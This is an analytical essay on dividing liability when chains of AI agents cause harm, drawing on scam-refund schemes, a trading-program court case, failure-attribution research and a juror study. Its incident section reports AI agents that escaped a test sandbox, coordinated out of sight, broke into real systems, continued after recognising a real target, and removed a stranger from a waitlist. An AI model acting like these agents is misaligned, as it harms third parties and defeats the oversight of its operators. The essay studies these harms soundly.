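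An equal split also has weaknesses. A sending firm that used to refund the whole loss now recovers half, so in theory it has less reason to stop its customers' payments. It also has less reason to check claims. If it spends £200 on an investigation that exposes a false £300 claim, the two firms together gain £100, but the sending firm saves only £150 and so loses £50. Some firms told Frontier Economics that large senders were reluctant to investigate low-value cases that small receiving firms wanted to examine. PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026) also notes disagreements between senders and receivers over which claims qualify.

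The rule also doesn't require online platforms or telecoms companies to pay anything, though they could stop scams earlier. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of cases and 30% of losses, and those that start with phone calls or texts make up another 12% of cases and 31% of losses.

### Singapore's ordered scheme

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework included telecoms companies from the start. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, announced the scheme on behalf of itself and IMDA, which regulates telecoms, in *Implementation Of Shared Responsibility Framework From 16 December 2024* (2024). The scheme covers phishing, in which a customer enters account details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to take money.

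Each company has a list of duties. Banks must notify customers of outgoing payments, for instance, and telecoms companies must filter text messages for malicious links. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* sets out the order in which they answer. The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money. For a loss of S$10,000, the results are:

| Bank met its duties? | Telecoms company met its duties? | Bank pays | Telecoms company pays | Customer bears |
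|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| No | Yes | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| Yes | No | S$0 | S$10,000 | S$0 |
| Yes | Yes | S$0 | S$0 | S$10,000 |

Nobody has to calculate percentages, and a company that breaks a duty risks paying the whole loss instead of half. But a telecoms company pays nothing under the scheme for its own failure whenever the bank has failed too. A bank that has met every duty also gains nothing under the scheme by doing more, whereas a British bank saves money on every scam it prevents.

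The list of duties therefore has to be well chosen. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* describes one meant for cases where criminals empty an account quickly. If more than half of a large balance leaves within 24 hours, the bank must block the payment or hold it for at least 24 hours. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) acknowledges that this duty has delayed some legitimate payments. A similar duty for AI agents might require that any instruction to delete most of a database be held until a person confirms it.

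Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The number of cases fell by only 18%, so the average loss dropped by more than half. A hold on large withdrawals, which banks had to introduce by the middle of 2025, should have this effect.

However, losses from job scams, in which victims usually send the money themselves, also fell by 45%. The scheme doesn't cover those losses, so other measures must have helped. The police credit faster blocking of scam websites and directives to Apple, Google and Meta, among other things.

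The scheme's reach is small in any case. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams, and phishing accounted for about 2% of the money lost. Many customers still have to dispute losses with their banks. Chor (2026) reports in *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year* that Singapore's financial dispute centre handled 1,515 fraud and scam claims in the year to June 2026, up 18%.

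### What these industries have that agent chains lack

| | American nuclear power | British payments | Singapore's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Owners of 95 reactors | Many firms, but 23 handle 95% of payments | Banks, some payment firms and mobile operators |
| Entry | Regulator's licence | Regulated payment firms | Regulated companies |
| Common standards | Regulations, INPO's criteria and accredited training | Common refund rules; firms choose their own controls | A list of duties for each kind of company |
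| Data sharing | Peer inspections and exchange of operating experience | Firms report claims, but real-time sharing has stalled | Growing, with police involvement |

British firms blamed the lack of data sharing partly on cost. Sharing is worth little until most firms take part, and it may cost small firms more than they gain. Singapore's police tried sending banks details of accounts linked to scams, and the banks found at least one unreported account for every account on the list. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that a law passed in September 2026 lets the police order banks and telecoms companies to share information.

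Model developers are the AI companies most like reactor owners. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so they could inspect one another and would all suffer from a public backlash. But they can't keep out a careless newcomer, especially one that builds on a model anybody can download. They are also direct rivals, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another how they worked.

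Tool vendors meet fewer of these conditions, since there are many of them and anyone can become one. MCP gives them a common way to connect to agents, but it does not show whether a tool is safe. A marketplace could control entry, set standards and collect incident reports, much as regulators do for payment firms. Deployers are too numerous and varied for a single pool. A hospital and a travel agency that use the same agent have few standards or records in common, although in some fields, such as banking, a regulator already controls who may operate.

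The British split could still work between two agents in such a marketplace, because every exchange over A2A has a calling agent and a remote agent, just as every payment has an identifiable sender and receiver. If Alice's assistant had passed her booking to a second agent that broke into Z's servers, Y could compensate Z and recover half from the second agent's operator. Nobody would have to decide which agent was at fault, so the rule would also cover two agents that are safe alone but dangerous together. To recover its half, Y would need the second operator to be solvent and within legal reach, which British regulation largely ensures for payment firms.

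Losses are harder to divide in longer chains. Criminals often move stolen money from the first mule account to another, but only the first receiving firm shares the cost of the refund. Firms also reported fewer measures against these onward transfers than against the original payments. A marketplace could let each operator recover half of its cost from the next agent's operator. With three agents and a $100,000 loss, Y would bear $50,000 and the other two operators $25,000 each, so the operator whose agent broke into Z might pay only a quarter of the damage.

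## Recorded harms by AI agents and who has answered for them

Public reports of harm by AI agents contain no equivalent of the British refund figures. They usually name the company whose model caused the harm, but none of the accounts below mentions a payment to a victim. The table covers ten incidents, four of which share a row.

| Incident | Model developer | Who built and ran the agent | Who suffered harm | What they admitted | Legal action |
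|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face; owners of four accounts on other services | OpenAI: it "should never have occurred" | California is suing OpenAI |
| Four intrusions during security tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, in test environments built by Irregular | Four unnamed third parties | Anthropic: a misconfiguration gave its models internet access | None reported |
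| British government security test, reported August 2026 | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Not named | The institute reported unauthorised actions online | None reported |
| Takeover of a German wiki, reported September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | The wiki | OpenAI confirmed it | None reported |
| Gym booking in Melbourne, April 2026 | Anthropic | A user, with the OpenClaw software | Another customer; the gym | The user says he never meant to remove anyone | None reported |
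| Deleted company database, April 2026 | Anthropic | Not named | The company | Not stated | None reported |
| Shopping on Amazon through users' accounts | Not at issue | Perplexity | Amazon, by its own account | Not stated | Amazon won a preliminary injunction |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and while looking for the answers to the test, they had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown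 flaw in another company's software.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes many agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. Some refused to take part. OpenAI ran all the agents, so responsibility didn't have to be divided among several operators. If five companies had run them, a court would have found it very hard to decide how much each company contributed to the harm. OpenAI could perhaps claim a contribution from the maker of the flawed software, but OpenAI had relied on that software to keep its agents off the internet.

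Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law. A claimant would then have to prove negligence, and OpenAI's report would help. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it improved the monitor with hindsight, so the estimate may overstate what the earlier version would have caught.

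Hugging Face has shown little public interest in suing. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent and praised OpenAI's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders and helped it improve its security. This help has some value, but OpenAI did not describe it as compensation.

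Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general sued the company in November. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face, but a large enough payment could deter carelessness even when the victim does not sue, much like a pollution charge paid to the state. However, it is difficult to work out what profit a company makes from an internal test. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

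OpenAI had already suffered delays by then. It had paused part of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour. Companies can evidently have reasons to change their practices before a court orders them to pay, though OpenAI may also have expected lawsuits.

### A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner

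OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. A partner company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for a fictional target.

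In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the organisation was real, whereas a newer model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, though it also criticises some of the models' behaviour.

The incidents involved a bad hand-off between two companies. Anthropic believes that measures on either side could have prevented them or made them less likely. When either company can make the same check, each may leave it to the other. Joint and several liability would spare the victims from having to prove which company should have made it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment to fix its procedures but not an offer to pay the whole loss.

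A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light later. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. A fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it entered a third party's system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek reports that Irregular had built this test too. A working way to stop would probably have cost little, and Anthropic was responsible for providing one.

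The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known that they had a claim, and then no allocation rule would have made either company pay. The review also gave possible claimants evidence against Anthropic. Arlen found the same problem with employers who monitor their staff. Courts or legislatures could reduce penalties for companies that promptly find and report their own intrusions, while still making them compensate the victims.

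In another case, the developer and the operator were separate organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The gym booking

A case similar to IMDA's hypothetical about Alice and her midnight class occurred in Melbourne in April 2026, a month before IMDA published it. The BBC report *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) describes how Andrew Bird asked an AI agent to book him into a popular pilates class. The agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, then raised the possibility of moving up, the agent removed the person at the top and told him he was now third. It could not undo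 this, so Bird had it write a report warning the gym about the flaw in its booking system.

Bird gave the agent its instructions and access. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which is independent of Anthropic according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, although Bird had connected it to Anthropic's Claude. The booking system did not check whether a user had permission to cancel somebody else's place. Any of the parties involved could have prevented the harm, but the gym's supplier could probably have done so for every customer at once, at the lowest cost.

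What Bird asked for would matter in court because someone who requests a result takes on more responsibility than someone who asks a question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says that he asked the agent to move him up the list, whereas The Next Web says that he asked whether it could and that the agent had already tried. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident.

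A lawsuit over one place on a waiting list would cost far more than the loss, so probably nobody will test these arguments. If agents cause many such small losses, liability will do little to prevent them unless victims can sue together or a regulator acts for them. In response, ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and told online services to check their software for weaknesses.

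### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns access rather than an accident. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy products. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent in March 2026 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The court held that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers', and Amazon had not given it. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

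An injunction stops conduct without requiring payment for it. If the ruling stands, a website will be able to refuse an agent before any harm occurs, much as cautious borrowers in the Peruvian experiments could refuse reckless partners. But a website may also refuse a safe agent for commercial reasons. PYMNTS cites a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that platforms could use this power to protect their advertising revenue.

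### How many of these are chains

In six of the ten incidents, more than one organisation supplied or ran parts of the system: Anthropic's four tests, the British institute's test and the gym booking. The wiki incident, Amazon's dispute and the Hugging Face intrusion each involved a single company's agents. The first two also had only one apparent victim, while the intrusion had several. The deleted database is hard to classify because IMDA mentions it only in a footnote, which cites a newspaper report about Claude, and does not name the coding agent's maker.

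None of the published accounts of the ten cases describes one company's agent passing work to another company's. PYMNTS said in June that disputes over chains of agents from different vendors "have not fully arrived yet". The cases so far therefore offer some evidence about faulty parts and misunderstandings between suppliers, but almost none about how agents from separate companies fail together.

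These incidents are also an unusual sample. Six occurred in cybersecurity tests, which companies often run with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Many became known only because a company chose to look for them and publish what it found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January incident, and a later one covered 481 million and found no more. Outsiders, however, discovered the wiki takeover, in which OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German site.

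A company that discloses an incident also decides how much to reveal. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into, so nobody else can ask them whether they received any money. American congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. Basic facts can also remain in dispute. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI says it used the model only internally and never intended to release it.

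Private settlements would bias the public record further. Companies that do business together have good reasons to settle quietly, so they may have paid compensation that was never reported. The reports also cannot show whether the threat of liability prevented other incidents, because they cover only incidents that happened.

### Two trading programs and a price 250 times too high

Courts have decided at least one dispute over a deal between two companies' programs, though neither program used a language model. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on whether the deal, which no human had approved, was binding.

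Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to keep the market supplied with offers. B2C2 traded there with a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. When Boonen's program lacked enough market data to calculate a price, it used a fixed price of ten bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017, the exchange Quoine failed to update some of its systems properly, and its program stopped making offers. With few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. The software then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, a fallback price set by B2C2. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades,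 although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers mistakenly believed that the exchange would never trade for them at such a price, and B2C2 knew or should have known this. But software doesn't know anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered what he learned between then and the trades. They found that he had not acted with that knowledge or purpose, so the bargain stood and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

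Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. He thought a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would immediately have recognised a fundamental error.

These tests give companies different reasons to take care. Suppose Alice's assistant agrees to pay a studio's booking agent $10,000 for a $40 class. Under the majority's test, the sale probably stands unless the studio's programmer foresaw that only a mistaken buyer would accept. If Y has to reimburse Alice, it has a strong reason to build in a spending limit, but the studio has little reason to check for absurd prices. Under Mance's test, the studio can't keep the extra $9,960, so it gains nothing from letting its agent charge such prices, and Y has less reason to worry about paying them.

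The majority's test also suits Boonen's program better than a modern agent. His program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same result), so what he knew when he wrote it was a reasonable guide to what it would do. A language model can choose a price that nobody programmed, and a court would have to decide whether to examine what the model developer, the system provider or the studio knew. Mance's test avoids that question because it depends on the trade itself. It works well for a price 250 times too high, but it would not help a buyer whose agent had overpaid by 20%, since a reasonable seller might see nothing wrong.

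## Experiments on finding who was at fault

The judges in *Quoine* knew which program had set the absurd price. When a chain of language-model agents goes wrong, finding the source of the error may be the hardest part of the case, and every rule that divides damages by fault depends on it. Researchers have tested whether software can use the logs to trace a failure to one agent, and how ordinary people divide blame when one of the parties they could blame is an AI system.

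### How the tracing tests work

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark on which most of this research builds. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents, which were trying to answer practical questions using methods such as browsing the web and reading files. Three experts studied the logs and marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would have made the run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

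This definition resembles the "but for" test in law, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A court can find that several defendants meet that test, but the benchmark allows only one answer. Suppose one company's agent sends wrong payment figures and another company's agent skips a check that would have caught them. Correcting either error would have prevented the loss, but under the benchmark's definition all the blame falls on the first company.

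The experts found the work hard. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Paying for 27 minutes of expert time would be a minor expense in a $100,000 lawsuit.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to a language model, GPT-4o. They tried three methods: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. Showing it the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for finding the step with the mistake, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

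The model did better at identifying which agent caused the most failures across all the runs of one system. It got this right with each method. A regulator with logs from hundreds of accidents might therefore learn which company's product causes the most accidents, even if it can't reliably say who caused any particular one.

### Results in 2026

Tracing has improved a lot since then, partly because models are better and partly because researchers now organise the log before a model judges who was at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong answer and works back through the steps that fed into it. A language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues,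 2026), one agent maps what each part of the run took from earlier parts, and another uses the map to choose which parts of the log to read.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on hand-offs between agents. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The method checks whether each agent faithfully used what it received, which separates the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. Courts would want to make the same distinction between companies.

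The table shows how often each method was right when it did not have the correct answer to the original question. The short logs have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents that software assembled for each question. The long logs have up to 130 steps and come from a single system that people designed.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
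|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Under strict liability, identifying the right agent may be enough, because that usually identifies the company. Under negligence, the victim must also show what the company did wrong, which is much harder if nobody can find the step where the error occurred. Even the best method misses the exact step in two out of three long logs.

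Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how well penalising every company would work. In the earlier example of five companies and one data leak, penalising all five was worth $60,000 to society. If searching costs nothing, looking for the culprit is better only if the search names the right company more than about 64% of the time. Of the results on long logs, 59% is below that threshold, 64% is almost exactly at it and 74% is above it. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost only about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they tested, but getting complete logs from five companies would cost far more.

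Organising logs better can improve accuracy as much as using a better model. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent in short logs, without adding any information. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in finding the step at fault rose from 19.8% to 45.2%, while that of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used records of hand-offs to decide which steps a model should read closely. This method was slightly more accurate than its best rivals and used 66% to 90% less text, although on Who&When the model also had the correct answers.

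All these logs are easier to work with than logs from a real dispute. The researchers had one complete record of each run, and no company had a reason to withhold or edit its part. The failures were also wrong answers, which are usually easier to recognise than a breach of someone's rights.

### Errors that researchers planted

Some published figures are much higher. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the exact step 90.9% of the time on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), this benchmark's 12,326 failures began as successful runs. The benchmark's creators inserted one error into each run and kept only the cases in which the error changed the outcome, so they know what caused each failure without relying on expert opinion.

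But planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on 218 natural failures, its accuracy was 27.1%. Those failures come from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which also scores how often a method's answer is within a few steps of the correct step.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found one reason for the gap. They built a simple program that looked at each step's wording in isolation, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In that system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. Models they trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after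 the error.

On another benchmark, a similar word-based program found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural errors. A court that hears expert evidence from a tracing tool should therefore ask how the tool performs on natural failures, preferably in systems like the one in dispute.

### Re-running the agents

Most tracing methods use only the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that the log alone can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. To show that an agent failed because of a message it received, investigators should restore the agent to the moment before it acted, change only that message, and let it continue.

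Restoring a past moment is hard because the saved copy can miss details that affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from software test runs in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies had identical digital fingerprints. In one experiment, five restored copies of each moment behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

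An expert could therefore repeat a reconstruction five times, get the same result each time and still be wrong about what happened. The differences did not change the final score in any of the 24 cases, and the experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Investigators would then have to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

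In a chain, they would also need every company to have kept a working copy of its agent as it was that day. A company that has since updated its model may be unable to provide one, even if it is acting in good faith.

### Computing each company's share

Identifying one culprit does not produce the percentages that several liability and contribution require. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, proposed in May 2026 to calculate them from provenance, meaning a record of how each decision came about. A party's causal contribution is

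κ(p) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where ω is the harm, τ is what the agents did, and τ₋ₚ is the same run with party p's relevant decisions removed or replaced by neutral ones. The contribution is thus the amount by which the party raised the chance of harm.

A party bears responsibility only if a reasonably informed company in its position could have foreseen the harm. Each such party's share is proportional to its contribution. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but did not.

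Hu and colleagues give no numerical example, so the figures here are invented to show how the formula could work in Alice's case. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the assistant would break into Z's servers, given how everyone had designed and used it.

| Party | Chance of a break-in without its decisions | Contribution | Foreseeable? | Share | Of a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 10% | 40 points | Yes | 50% | $50,000 |
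| Y, the system provider | 20% | 30 points | Yes | 37.5% | $37,500 |
| Browser tool vendor | 40% | 10 points | No | 0% | $0 |
| Institutions | – | – | – | 12.5% | $12,500 |

The contributions add up to 80 points, so the developer's 40 points give it half the responsibility. In the table, the tool vendor's part goes to institutions because the vendor could not have foreseen the harm. Unless a public fund covers this institutional share, Z and its customers lose that money. The formula does not determine who bears the vendor's part, and a court could instead divide everything between the developer and Y. The developer would then pay about $57,000 and Y about $43,000.

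The formula does handle two agents that are safe alone but dangerous together. Removing either one prevents the harm, so their contributions are equal and their companies split the loss, as under the Shapley value. However, if neither company could have foreseen the combination, neither owes anything and institutions bear the whole loss.

The formula fails when each of two companies would have caused the harm by itself. If two agents separately publish the same customer's data, removing either one leaves the chance of a leak at 100%. Both contributions are then zero, so the formula assigns no fault to either company, even though both were careless.

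Hu and colleagues tested part of the idea. On four benchmarks, their software used the early part of a run to predict whether the agent would fail, and it performed much better than chance. In a web-browsing task, for example, a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through signalled a 51% risk of failure. Such predictions are useful for stopping an agent in time, but they estimate the total risk, not how much each company added to it. Hu and colleagues relied on judgement to link these warning signs to the developer of a skill or the operator of a platform.

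Even perfect percentages would leave Holmström's problem unsolved, because the shares never add up to more than the loss.

### The records this would require

Both tracing and the formula depend on records that companies may not keep or share.

| Question | Record needed | Who could have it in a chain that uses A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Which company is behind each part? | A list of models, tools and agents with their suppliers | Each operator, for its own agent; the Agent Card gives an address but need not reveal suppliers |
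| For whom was the agent acting? | The identity of the user or company that asked | The calling company; A2A has no standard place to pass it on |
| What did the agents tell each other? | Messages and files, with times | Both companies in each exchange |
| What did each agent do with them? | Model outputs, tool calls and permissions | Only that agent's operator and perhaps its suppliers |
| What would have happened otherwise? | A restorable copy, including the model version and any random inputs | The operator and model developer, if they saved one |
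| What could each company have foreseen? | Test results, warnings and earlier incidents | Each company separately |

Standards for these records are incomplete. Hu and colleagues wrote that no existing framework for building agents produced the provenance their method needs. Bakish and colleagues mention several products engineers already use to examine agent runs, including LangSmith and Phoenix. Phoenix builds on OpenTelemetry, an open system for recording what software does, and shows a run as a tree of nested steps.

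A common format would make it easier to combine logs from different companies, which could use the A2A task number to match their entries. But these products mainly help a company debug its own agents. A common format does not require anyone to keep a log, protect it from later changes or show it to a victim.

Companies, like the employers in Arlen's work, may prefer not to record what they knew. Hu and colleagues try to remove the advantage of ignorance by asking what a reasonably informed company should have known. A court could go further and presume that a company with no test results would have found the problem by testing.

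### How mock jurors divided blame

Logs can show what happened, but in many American cases a jury decides how much fault each party bears. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people do this with 199 American participants whom they recruited online. Each one judged two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. In the data-loss case, an AI system deletes business files after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. The study had three phases:

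1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned legal rules about who pays, which the researchers varied at random. They divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

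In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% but noted that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. People who saw the AI systems they use every day as more human-like were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite suggest that judgements of blame depend heavily on the situation. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested.

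### Where the AI's share of the blame went

Three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Once they could no longer blame the AI, their answers diverged. The last two columns show what the victim would collect on a $100,000 loss if the user had no money.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
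|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Blamed the victim and user more, and the deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the deployer should answer for everything its AI system does, the second and third jurors both moved blame to the wrong people. By that standard, blame shifted to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If it is fair to treat the AI like a bankrupt defendant and spread its share in proportion, only the third juror did so. By that standard, blame shifted in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

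The higher figure better matches the law on employers, who are liable for an employee's whole share. But it also counts jurors who kept everyone's relative blame the same, so it is weak evidence of bias against victims, and the 27% figure is better. However, some participants might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice, and no comparison group answered the first question again without learning that the AI couldn't bear fault.

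Either shift gives the deployer less reason to take care. Under several liability, the deployer pays $55,000 on the first juror's verdict and $30,000 on the third's for the same conduct.

### Whether joint liability changed the verdicts

Under joint and several liability, a deployer with no fault owes nothing, but one with 1% of the fault may have to pay everything except the victim's own share. Jurors who want to help a victim might therefore find a rich company slightly at fault even when it wasn't.

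Few participants who learned about ordinary joint and several liability raised the deployer's share of fault above zero. The deployer's share started at zero in 58 of their 68 judgements, and participants raised it in only two of those 58. Compared with learning only rules without a threshold, learning about ordinary joint and several liability increased findings that favoured the victim by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). For a version that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault, the estimated increase was 6.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 14.9).

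Nguyen and colleagues also report a statistically significant shift of 3.9 points. That figure combines both kinds of joint liability with two rules that stop a careless victim from recovering damages, so it isn't an estimate for joint liability alone.

When participants did cross a threshold, they usually justified it with a new argument about the facts. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the scenario did not mention this. Such changes would be hard for a judge to detect.

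The study probably understates the temptation to bend the facts so that the victim gets compensated. The researchers did not tell participants that the user might be unable to pay, so nobody needed to do this. Real jurors may guess that a company has more money than an individual. They also hear lawyers argue and must reach a verdict together.

### The case for joint liability among careless deployers and users

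Nguyen and colleagues suggest that American legislatures apply joint and several liability when two or more parties cause an indivisible harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. If jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user with little money, the victim can still collect that share from the deployer. They cite as precedents environmental laws that keep joint liability for pollution, and they accept that the rule could burden small AI companies.

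The proposal solves only part of the problem. It does not help when blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements. In the table, joint liability raises the victim's recovery under the third juror's verdict from $30,000 to $75,000, but that is still $15,000 less than under the first juror's verdict. The proposal also does not help if jurors find the deployer faultless.

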